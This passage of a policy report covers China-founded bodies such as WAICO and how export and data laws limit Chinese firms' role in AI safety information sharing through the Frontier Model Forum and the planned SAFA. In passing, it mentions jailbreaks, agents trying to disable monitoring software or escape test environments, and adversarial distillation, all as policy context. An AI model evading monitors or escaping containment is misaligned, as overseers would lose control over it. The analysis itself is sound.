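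SparkLink could easily end up the same way. If Chinese regulators or large Chinese buyers demanded it, foreign manufacturers would probably add it to the products they sell in China. The owners of SparkLink patents would then earn money, but phones would still have Bluetooth.

### An internet conference and a plan for a global grid

The World Internet Conference began in November 2014 as an annual meeting in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the Chinese internet, organized it with the provincial government. At the first meeting, the organizers slipped a draft declaration under delegates' hotel doors late at night, asking them to endorse each country's right to govern its own internet. Some delegates objected, and the organizers dropped it. Western companies kept attending. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai spoke there in 2017,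 although China blocked Google's search engine.

In July 2022 the World Internet Conference became a membership organization based in Beijing, chaired by the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Six organizations initiated the change, including Alibaba, Tencent and CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, which receives reports of software flaws. The only foreign initiator was GSMA, the mobile operators' association. About 100 companies, institutions and individuals from nearly 20 countries joined at the start.

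GSMA's part in this is the best example of a Western-led body helping to found a Chinese one. But GSMA didn't hand over any of its work. Operators still use GSMA's roaming contracts and phone identifiers, and the conference offers nothing similar. GSMA earns much of its income from events and has three Chinese operators on its board, so joining was an easy way to please important members.

The conference mostly produces meetings, reports and awards. It set up a committee on AI in November 2024 and held its first Asia-Pacific summit in Hong Kong in April 2025. It doesn't write the protocols that carry internet traffic, so it can't replace the IETF. It is more like the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which also brings governments and companies together without binding them to anything. It isn't clear how the cost is split between members and the Chinese government, but a ministry-level agency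 organizes the conference, so it probably doesn't depend on dues.

GEIDCO, the Global Energy Interconnection Development and Cooperation Organization, had the more ambitious goal of connecting power grids worldwide. Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed at the United Nations in September 2015 that countries discuss the idea. High-voltage lines would carry solar power from deserts and wind power from the far north to distant cities. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, launched GEIDCO in Beijing in March 2016. State Grid's chairman, Liu Zhenya, also became chairman of GEIDCO. The vice-chairmen included Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, and Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

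GEIDCO started with about 80 members from 14 countries and later reported more than 1,000. It has published many plans and studies, including a design for a worldwide backbone of power lines, but building the lines has proved much harder. In March 2016 State Grid, SoftBank and the main Korean and Russian grid companies agreed to study links across Northeast Asia, but they don't appear to have built any. A country that imports much of its electricity through a neighbor's cable risks having that neighbor cut off its supply, and few governments in the region trust one another enough to accept that risk.

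State Grid has done better abroad as an ordinary contractor than through GEIDCO. It won its first contract for a very long high-voltage line in Brazil in 2014, two years before GEIDCO existed. It also stayed active in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the main standards organization for electrical equipment, and its former chairman Shu Yinbiao was the IEC's president from 2020 to 2022. Since China's power industry could win the IEC's top post, it had little need to replace the organization.

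### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

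Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as the first of its kind, but that depends on the definition. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich democracies started in June 2020, also brings governments together on AI, though it has no founding treaty.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Each member has one vote in the council. Members seek consensus but can otherwise decide by what appears to be a two-thirds majority, according to Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Kommersant, 2026), which also reports that the agreement limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI. Under these voting rules China has no veto, and with 38 members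 voting it would need 12 others to join it in blocking a proposal. But China provides the headquarters and is far ahead of most members in AI, so its influence will be much greater than one vote.

WAICO's purpose seems to have shifted since Li's proposal. In 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. SESEC now lists WAICO's first priority as training people and widening access to AI in developing countries, followed by matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and then supporting the UN's work. But RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, still lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main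 functions.

#### Who joined and who stayed away

The 29 original signatories were 13 Asian countries (counting Russia), ten African, four Latin American and two European.

| Region | Signatories († = signed on July 30 or 31, 2026; the others signed on July 16) |
|---|---|
| Asia | Brunei†, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran†, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam† |
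| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan†, Tanzania†, Togo†, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica†, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia†, Serbia |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures. By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

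None of the 37 countries in the table belongs to the European Union. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea are also missing, as expected. The absence of India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates is more telling, because they have large AI ambitions and good reasons to deal with both sides. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its ties with other countries, and warns that it could lose influence over the rules as a result.

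Membership of WAICO doesn't prevent a country from working with the United States. Kazakhstan, a WAICO member, also belongs to the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, along with India, Singapore and the Emirates, according to The Asset.

A Chinese research center quoted by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's territory and population. China accounts for a large part of that. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, so the organization would bring together one major AI producer and many customers.

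#### Companies and results so far

Companies can't be members of WAICO. SESEC reports that WAICO's council may give observer status to other states and to intergovernmental organizations, which also excludes companies. The council can set up working groups and might invite companies' engineers to them. Chinese suppliers could still gain a good deal if WAICO introduced them to governments that wanted to buy AI systems. But a company that wanted to warn its competitors about a dangerous model would have no obvious place in WAICO to do it.

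By early December 2026, WAICO had done little beyond adding members and starting to organize itself, although Chinese officials speak of it as established. In August it was still settling its leadership. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organization running (Yicai, 2026). He said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

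China itself made the most concrete promises around WAICO's launch. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI centers with regional groups such as the African Union, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China could have offered the training without a new organization, and it isn't clear whether WAICO will run it or who will pay for WAICO's staff.

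### Did exclusion lead China to found these organizations?

Some people argue that excluding Chinese companies and officials pushes China to build rival organizations. Others think Beijing would build them anyway because it wants more influence over international rules. SESEC takes the second view of WAICO, calling it the product of years of work on an alternative system of governance. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* likewise describes China as seeking to design that order. The Chinese government says it was responding to developing countries' calls for help with AI, according to CGTN (2026).

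If exclusion were the cause, it should come first.

| Organization | When it began | Earlier exclusion that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Annual meeting in 2014, membership organization in July 2022 | None for the meeting. In April 2022 the US and about 60 partners signed a declaration on the internet without China |
| GEIDCO | March 2016 | None: Chinese grid companies were active in the IEC |
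| SparkLink | September 2020 | Several technical bodies restricted Huawei in May 2019 |
| WAICO | Proposed in July 2025, signed in July 2026 | GPAI started without China in June 2020, and US chip controls began in October 2022 |

GEIDCO and the original Wuzhen meeting began too early for exclusion to have caused them. Xi and State Grid wanted to promote a technology, and China's internet regulator wanted support for state control of the internet. The American declaration of April 2022 might have encouraged the regulator to turn its conference into an organization. But it did so less than three months later, and recruiting 100 members from nearly 20 countries probably took longer.

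SparkLink fits the exclusion argument much better. Huawei had just learned that an American order could remove it from a standards group's member list within days, so it had good reason to want an alternative beyond the US government's reach. Its quick return to the lists in 2019 wouldn't have removed that fear. But Huawei also had commercial reasons to want a standard in which it owned many of the patents, and China was already promoting its own wireless technology, WAPI, 16 years before anyone suspended Huawei. Exclusion probably made SparkLink happen sooner and gave other Chinese companies a reason to support it, though SparkLink might have happened anyway.

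WAICO is harder to judge. China had been outside GPAI for five years when Li proposed it, and American controls were limiting the chips China could buy. But the proposal also had an earlier Chinese source. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. Xi announced that initiative one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, but his officials must have drafted the text before then. Two weeks later China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration, so the governments most worried about advanced AI were not excluding it at the time. The American supply chain initiative began in December 2025, five months after Li's speech, so it can't explain WAICO.

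So exclusion better explains why blacklisted companies set up new organizations than why the Chinese government does. Admitting Huawei to every technical committee probably wouldn't have stopped Beijing from founding WAICO. But excluding more Chinese companies would give them a stronger reason to put money and engineers into alliances like SparkLink.

### Membership of both kinds of body

Chinese companies haven't left the Western-led organizations to support the Chinese-founded ones. Huawei returned to the Wi-Fi Alliance and the Bluetooth SIG in 2019 and continued to play a leading part in Wi-Fi standards work. Alibaba and Tencent helped found the World Internet Conference but apparently still had teams in FIRST in 2026. The Chinese government has acted similarly. In February 2025 it signed the Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, and five months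 later it proposed WAICO.

Keeping both memberships is evidence against replacement so far, though a company that planned to leave later would also keep both. Where a company first proposes its inventions would be better evidence. If Huawei began offering its best ideas on short-range wireless to SparkLink and stopped proposing them for Wi-Fi, Wi-Fi would gradually lose an important contributor, even if Huawei stayed on the member list.

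The clearest evidence that SparkLink was replacing a Western-led organization would be a Samsung or Apple phone that used its technology outside China, or a Western chipmaker that joined because customers in Europe asked for the technology. Chinese rules could lead companies to adopt it inside China, as happened with WAPI, so sales there are weak evidence of whether foreigners prefer it.

WAICO could become a real rival without admitting any company. If it wrote guidelines for AI systems, and Brazil and Indonesia required government suppliers to follow them, American developers seeking contracts there would have to comply with rules their own government had no vote on. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Most members buy their AI from abroad, and they can keep buying from American companies too unless WAICO's standards make that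 difficult.

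## What do AI safety bodies share, and which laws limit Chinese firms' part in them?

AI safety bodies share guidance, test methods, incident reports and secret findings about models' dangerous capabilities. American law lets a blacklisted Chinese company receive published guidance and most draft test methods, but members would usually need a license to give it confidential technical reports. Other Chinese companies face fewer American limits, but Chinese law restricts what any Chinese company may send abroad. The main existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists no Chinese company as a member. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning another body but don't appear to have said whether it would admit foreign companies.

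### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is an American nonprofit in the tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby, according to the forum's *Our mission*. Member fees fund it, and members' representatives sit on its board. It focuses on the most serious dangers, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

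The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, a statement to Congress by the forum's executive director (Meserole, 2026). In August the forum's homepage named only the founders. Amazon and Meta may have left, or the homepage may be incomplete.

The entry criteria don't mention nationality. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in mid-2025, asks for three things:

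- the ability to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- a record of taking safety seriously, including published guidelines for assessing risks, reviews that can delay a release, and support for outside research
- a commitment to take part in the forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years

A "frontier" model has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. Some Chinese developers could probably meet that requirement. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, judged that Chinese companies were "clearly producing models at AI's frontier". The safety criterion leaves the forum more room for judgment.

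### What the forum's members tell one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three categories of information, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, including the people trying to break into or manipulate models and the methods they use. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a nuclear weapon or acting without human control.

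Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the arrangement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes, for example in biology. The forum did not say how many warnings members had sent or whether any had prevented an attack, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works.

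The forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. A Chinese developer could therefore in principle receive some information without joining. The forum has not named the companies.

A Chinese member might also be the subject of other members' warnings. Meserole told Congress that "foreign rivals" could use adversarial distillation to catch up with American developers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that does this secretly and on a large scale can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole noted that others had accused DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, of doing this to American models. American members would be unlikely to want a company they suspected of such copying to hear them discuss how to detect it.

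### The standards body that three developers are planning

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. It would check the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He based the idea on FINRA, a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms and is supervised by a government agency.

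OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

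According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Federal backing matters because FINRA's power comes largely from the law, which requires most brokerage firms to join. A purely private SAFA could set standards, but an AI developer could ignore them unless its customers, investors or insurers cared.

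*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li) gives the fullest account of SAFA's intended work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how developers should keep their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, and the planners worried about both the center's limited resources and possible duplication.

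The planners also had not decided who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments, but might include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people feared that this would shut open-model developers out of writing the rules. Several Chinese developers release their models openly, so they could be shut out too, even if SAFA never adopted a rule about nationality.

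SAFA doesn't appear to have started work by early December 2026, and none of the three companies seems to have stated a position on foreign members. Stan reported that OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The request suggests OpenAI wants some foreign participation, but an American-led effort could include allies and leave out China.

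Some of the same companies were among the six that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The one-page document sets no penalties or deadlines, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). An accord like this raises few export questions, because signing it doesn't require a company to tell its rivals anything.

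### Four kinds of information

The legal difficulty depends mostly on what passes between members.

| What members share | Example | Who receives it | Likely US position if one recipient is on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published practices | A guide to assessing dangerous capabilities | Anyone | No license needed |
| Test methods | A draft procedure for measuring whether an agent evades monitoring | Members first, then the public | No license needed if the technology is low-level and the work is for a standard they intend to publish |
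| Incident reports | An account of how an agent got out of a test environment | Usually an authority, sometimes other developers | License probably needed for confidential technical details |
| Secret findings | A new jailbreak that works on several models | A few trusted companies | License probably needed |

The Frontier Model Forum explains in a May 2026 paper that companies normally report incidents to an authority within a set time. In the forum's own exchange, by contrast, companies can warn one another before anything has gone wrong. The forum adds that a developer may also brief a government agency informally about early test results. A Chinese member would therefore want to know whether information it gave the forum could reach American officials.

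### American limits on sharing

The US government put Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three older Chinese AI companies, have been on the list since October 2019. Any of the four could legally join an American safety body, but the other members would have to be careful about what they told that company.

Controls on AI models themselves matter less for this kind of work, because the forum's members can describe a jailbreak or a test without handing over a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. In January 2025 BIS introduced a control on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

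Chip controls could become a problem if a body gave its members computers to run tests on. BIS's November 2026 rule deals with remote access to advanced chips, so a body might need legal advice before letting a Chinese developer use them over the internet. US law also bars Americans from knowingly helping certain Chinese military or weapons projects, even with technology that BIS doesn't otherwise control, so a finding about biological weapons would need particular care.

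Antitrust law applies to both American and Chinese members. Companies can usually share jailbreaks without breaking it, but a warning about an unreleased model's abilities may also reveal to competitors what a company will launch and when. An agreement to delay releases would be riskier, as the consumers' lawsuit against four AI companies in September 2026 suggests. The forum says its legal arrangements ensure that it complies with antitrust law.

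Even so, Meserole asked for clearer official guidance on what security information antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. By then the forum had been sharing information for more than a year, and all the members he named were American. Adding a Chinese company would make the export control question harder but leave much of the antitrust question unchanged.

### Chinese limits on sharing

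On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore probably let a foreign tester use its model over the internet, but might need a license to give the tester a copy of a restricted model.

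The draft exempts technology that a company has already published in a paper or an open-source release, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's draft and the American rules both mostly exempt published technology, but neither exemption covers a confidential discussion between an American and a Chinese developer.

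Data laws create a separate problem for incident reports. A useful report might include a long conversation between a user and a chatbot, and these often contain names, health details or other personal information. China's Personal Information Protection Law restricts sending such information abroad. The developer could remove it, but that takes work and may delete something an investigator needs. If officials considered the records "important data", the developer would need a government security assessment before sending them abroad.

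China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If a Chinese member shared a report with a private body, that body might later want to pass it to the FBI, so the member would need an agreement on such transfers before sending anything.

China's 2021 rules on reporting vulnerabilities to the government might apply too. They cover flaws in network products, and it isn't clear whether Chinese officials would treat a jailbreak as one. An American company deciding whether to warn a Chinese member about a jailbreak would probably assume they might.

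### One test method and one secret finding

Suppose an American developer and Zhipu belong to the same safety body. The American developer has written a procedure for testing whether an AI agent tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The procedure describes how to set up the test, how many times to run it and what counts as an attempt. The body plans to publish the procedure as a standard that any developer can use.

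The American company can probably send Zhipu the draft without a license. A procedure for testing products fits the exemption for published standards, and this one contains no technology that BIS controls strictly. The exemption depends on the activity, so the body doesn't have to be a traditional standards organization.

Developers often want to keep some test questions secret, because a model trained on them could pass without being safe. This is more complicated, but only the standard has to be public, so members could probably publish the procedure and keep a set of questions private. If the body later used those questions for confidential audits unrelated to a published standard, the company would have to check again whether it needed a license. Questions containing controlled details about a dangerous virus would not qualify.

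Now suppose the American company finds a jailbreak that makes several developers' models explain how to make a virus spread more easily. It wants to warn the other members privately so they can block the jailbreak. The forum's agreement covers this kind of warning, but the warning fails the published-standard test because the company isn't sharing it to write a standard and nobody intends to publish it. Publication would give the jailbreak to the people most likely to misuse it.

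The company would therefore probably need a license to tell Zhipu, even if the flaw were in Zhipu's own model. This isn't certain, because a short piece of text that tricks a chatbot may not always count as controlled "technology". A full report with the model's internal details and a suggested fix is more likely to count. The permanent permission for reporting flaws in Huawei's equipment doesn't extend to Zhipu.

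An unlisted Chinese developer could probably receive the jailbreak without a license if the jailbreak contained only low-level technology. The model's answers might need a license, since they could include biological information that BIS controls for all of China. The American company could send the jailbreak without the answers, or only warn that models were vulnerable to a certain kind of request. Either would be legally safer but would tell the recipient less about how serious the problem was.

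A similar problem arises if the Chinese company finds the jailbreak. China's vulnerability rules, if they apply, would let it tell each affected American developer about the flaw in that developer's own model, but probably not post the finding to the whole body.

### What Chinese developers promise and publish

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide which risks from their models would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The organizers had approached other Chinese companies, and Singer cautions that their absence doesn't necessarily mean they weren't interested.

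That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen of them had not signed the Seoul document. The companies promised to attack their own models to find serious weaknesses, to be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and to make people within the company responsible for safety. Some of the wording matches the Seoul document, so the Chinese drafters probably borrowed from it.

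The Seoul promises are mainly about limits that developers should not cross, while the Chinese document pays more attention to protecting data and infrastructure and has a separate commitment on open-source projects. Singer suggests that the Chinese government was trying to encourage AI and may have found firm limits too restrictive.

The Chinese pledge also has more official backing. A research institute under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides organized it. The alliance's earlier recommendations helped shape Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to take the pledge seriously, but it may still not publish its test results.

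Chinese developers have so far published few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a particular model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results available by release day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

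These figures cover only published tests, and the companies may have run others that they kept private. Some almost certainly did, because China requires safety assessments before many chatbots can serve the public, although these assessments focus heavily on banned political content. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and 857 models from nine companies must include many minor versions. A count of only the most capable models released since the December 2024 pledge, with the same count for American developers as a comparison, would be a better guide to whether the signatories kept their promises.

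The Frontier Model Forum asks members to publish their guidelines for managing risks but doesn't list publishing results for every model as a requirement, so poor disclosure wouldn't automatically keep a Chinese company out. However, the forum also wants evidence of safety reviews and support for outside research, which a company that publishes almost nothing would find harder to provide.

Chinese companies have joined American ones in AI work that carries less risk. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, became a "Gold Member" in October 2026. The foundation develops open standards that let AI agents work with other software and with one another. It had 305 members less than a year after it started. Its work resembles that of the telecoms standards bodies, and members don't have to tell one another how to break a model's safeguards.

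### What researchers take from older industries

Researchers who study US-China cooperation on AI tend to look for narrow subjects on which rivals can work together without helping each other's military. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers why countries have cooperated on sensitive technologies in the past. It concludes that shared safety procedures and ways of verifying promises might be suitable subjects. The main risk it identifies is that some safety research also makes models more capable or reveals secrets.

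In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper uses lessons from past cooperation to examine how each country could check that the other was keeping a promise about AI. It starts by turning broad goals into specific, checkable statements. For example, a promise to "develop AI safely" is too vague, but an inspector could check whether a developer had run a named test before releasing a model.

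The paper considers checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats them as complementary and acknowledges that some are much less mature than others. It is mainly about agreements between countries, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to an association of companies. But a safety body with Chinese and American members would have a similar problem, since each side would want some assurance that the other was doing what it said.

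Industry's own analogies are more practical. The Frontier Model Forum looks to cybersecurity, where companies have more experience of sharing warnings about attackers. Meserole recommended adding AI to the existing American channels for such warnings, because he expected that to be faster than creating new institutions. Hassabis took his model from finance. Both comparisons are about relations between companies and the American government, and neither was meant to explain how to include a Chinese member.

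Three American policy experts criticize the finance comparison in detail in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the article, *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they say that an inspector of brokerage firms never uncovers anything of great value to a foreign intelligence service, while someone who tests advanced AI models regularly will. They therefore want any AI standards body to have a secure way of handling classified information from the start.

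This is probably the strongest objection to the older examples, and it applies beyond finance. A nuclear review reveals little that would help an enemy build a weapon, but a tester who finds that a model can break into well-defended computers has found a possible weapon. If the body were secure enough to satisfy the American government, a Chinese company would find it very difficult to take part in such testing, although it could still help write public test methods.

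The same experts doubt that a body paid for by American AI companies would have much credibility abroad, and suggest including allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. That might satisfy Europeans or Japanese but would do little to satisfy China. The experts also warn that the science of testing AI models is immature. An airline auditor has hundreds of agreed standards to check against, while AI developers still disagree about what a good test is. If an American auditor failed a Chinese model, it would therefore be hard to show that safety was the reason.

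Companies also have a reason to work on tests together while the tests are immature, since American and Chinese developers could find mistakes in one another's methods before either had to pass an audit. Most of that work could be public. Cybersecurity offers a less encouraging precedent for sharing secret findings, since Microsoft has cut back the early warnings about security flaws that it gives Chinese companies.
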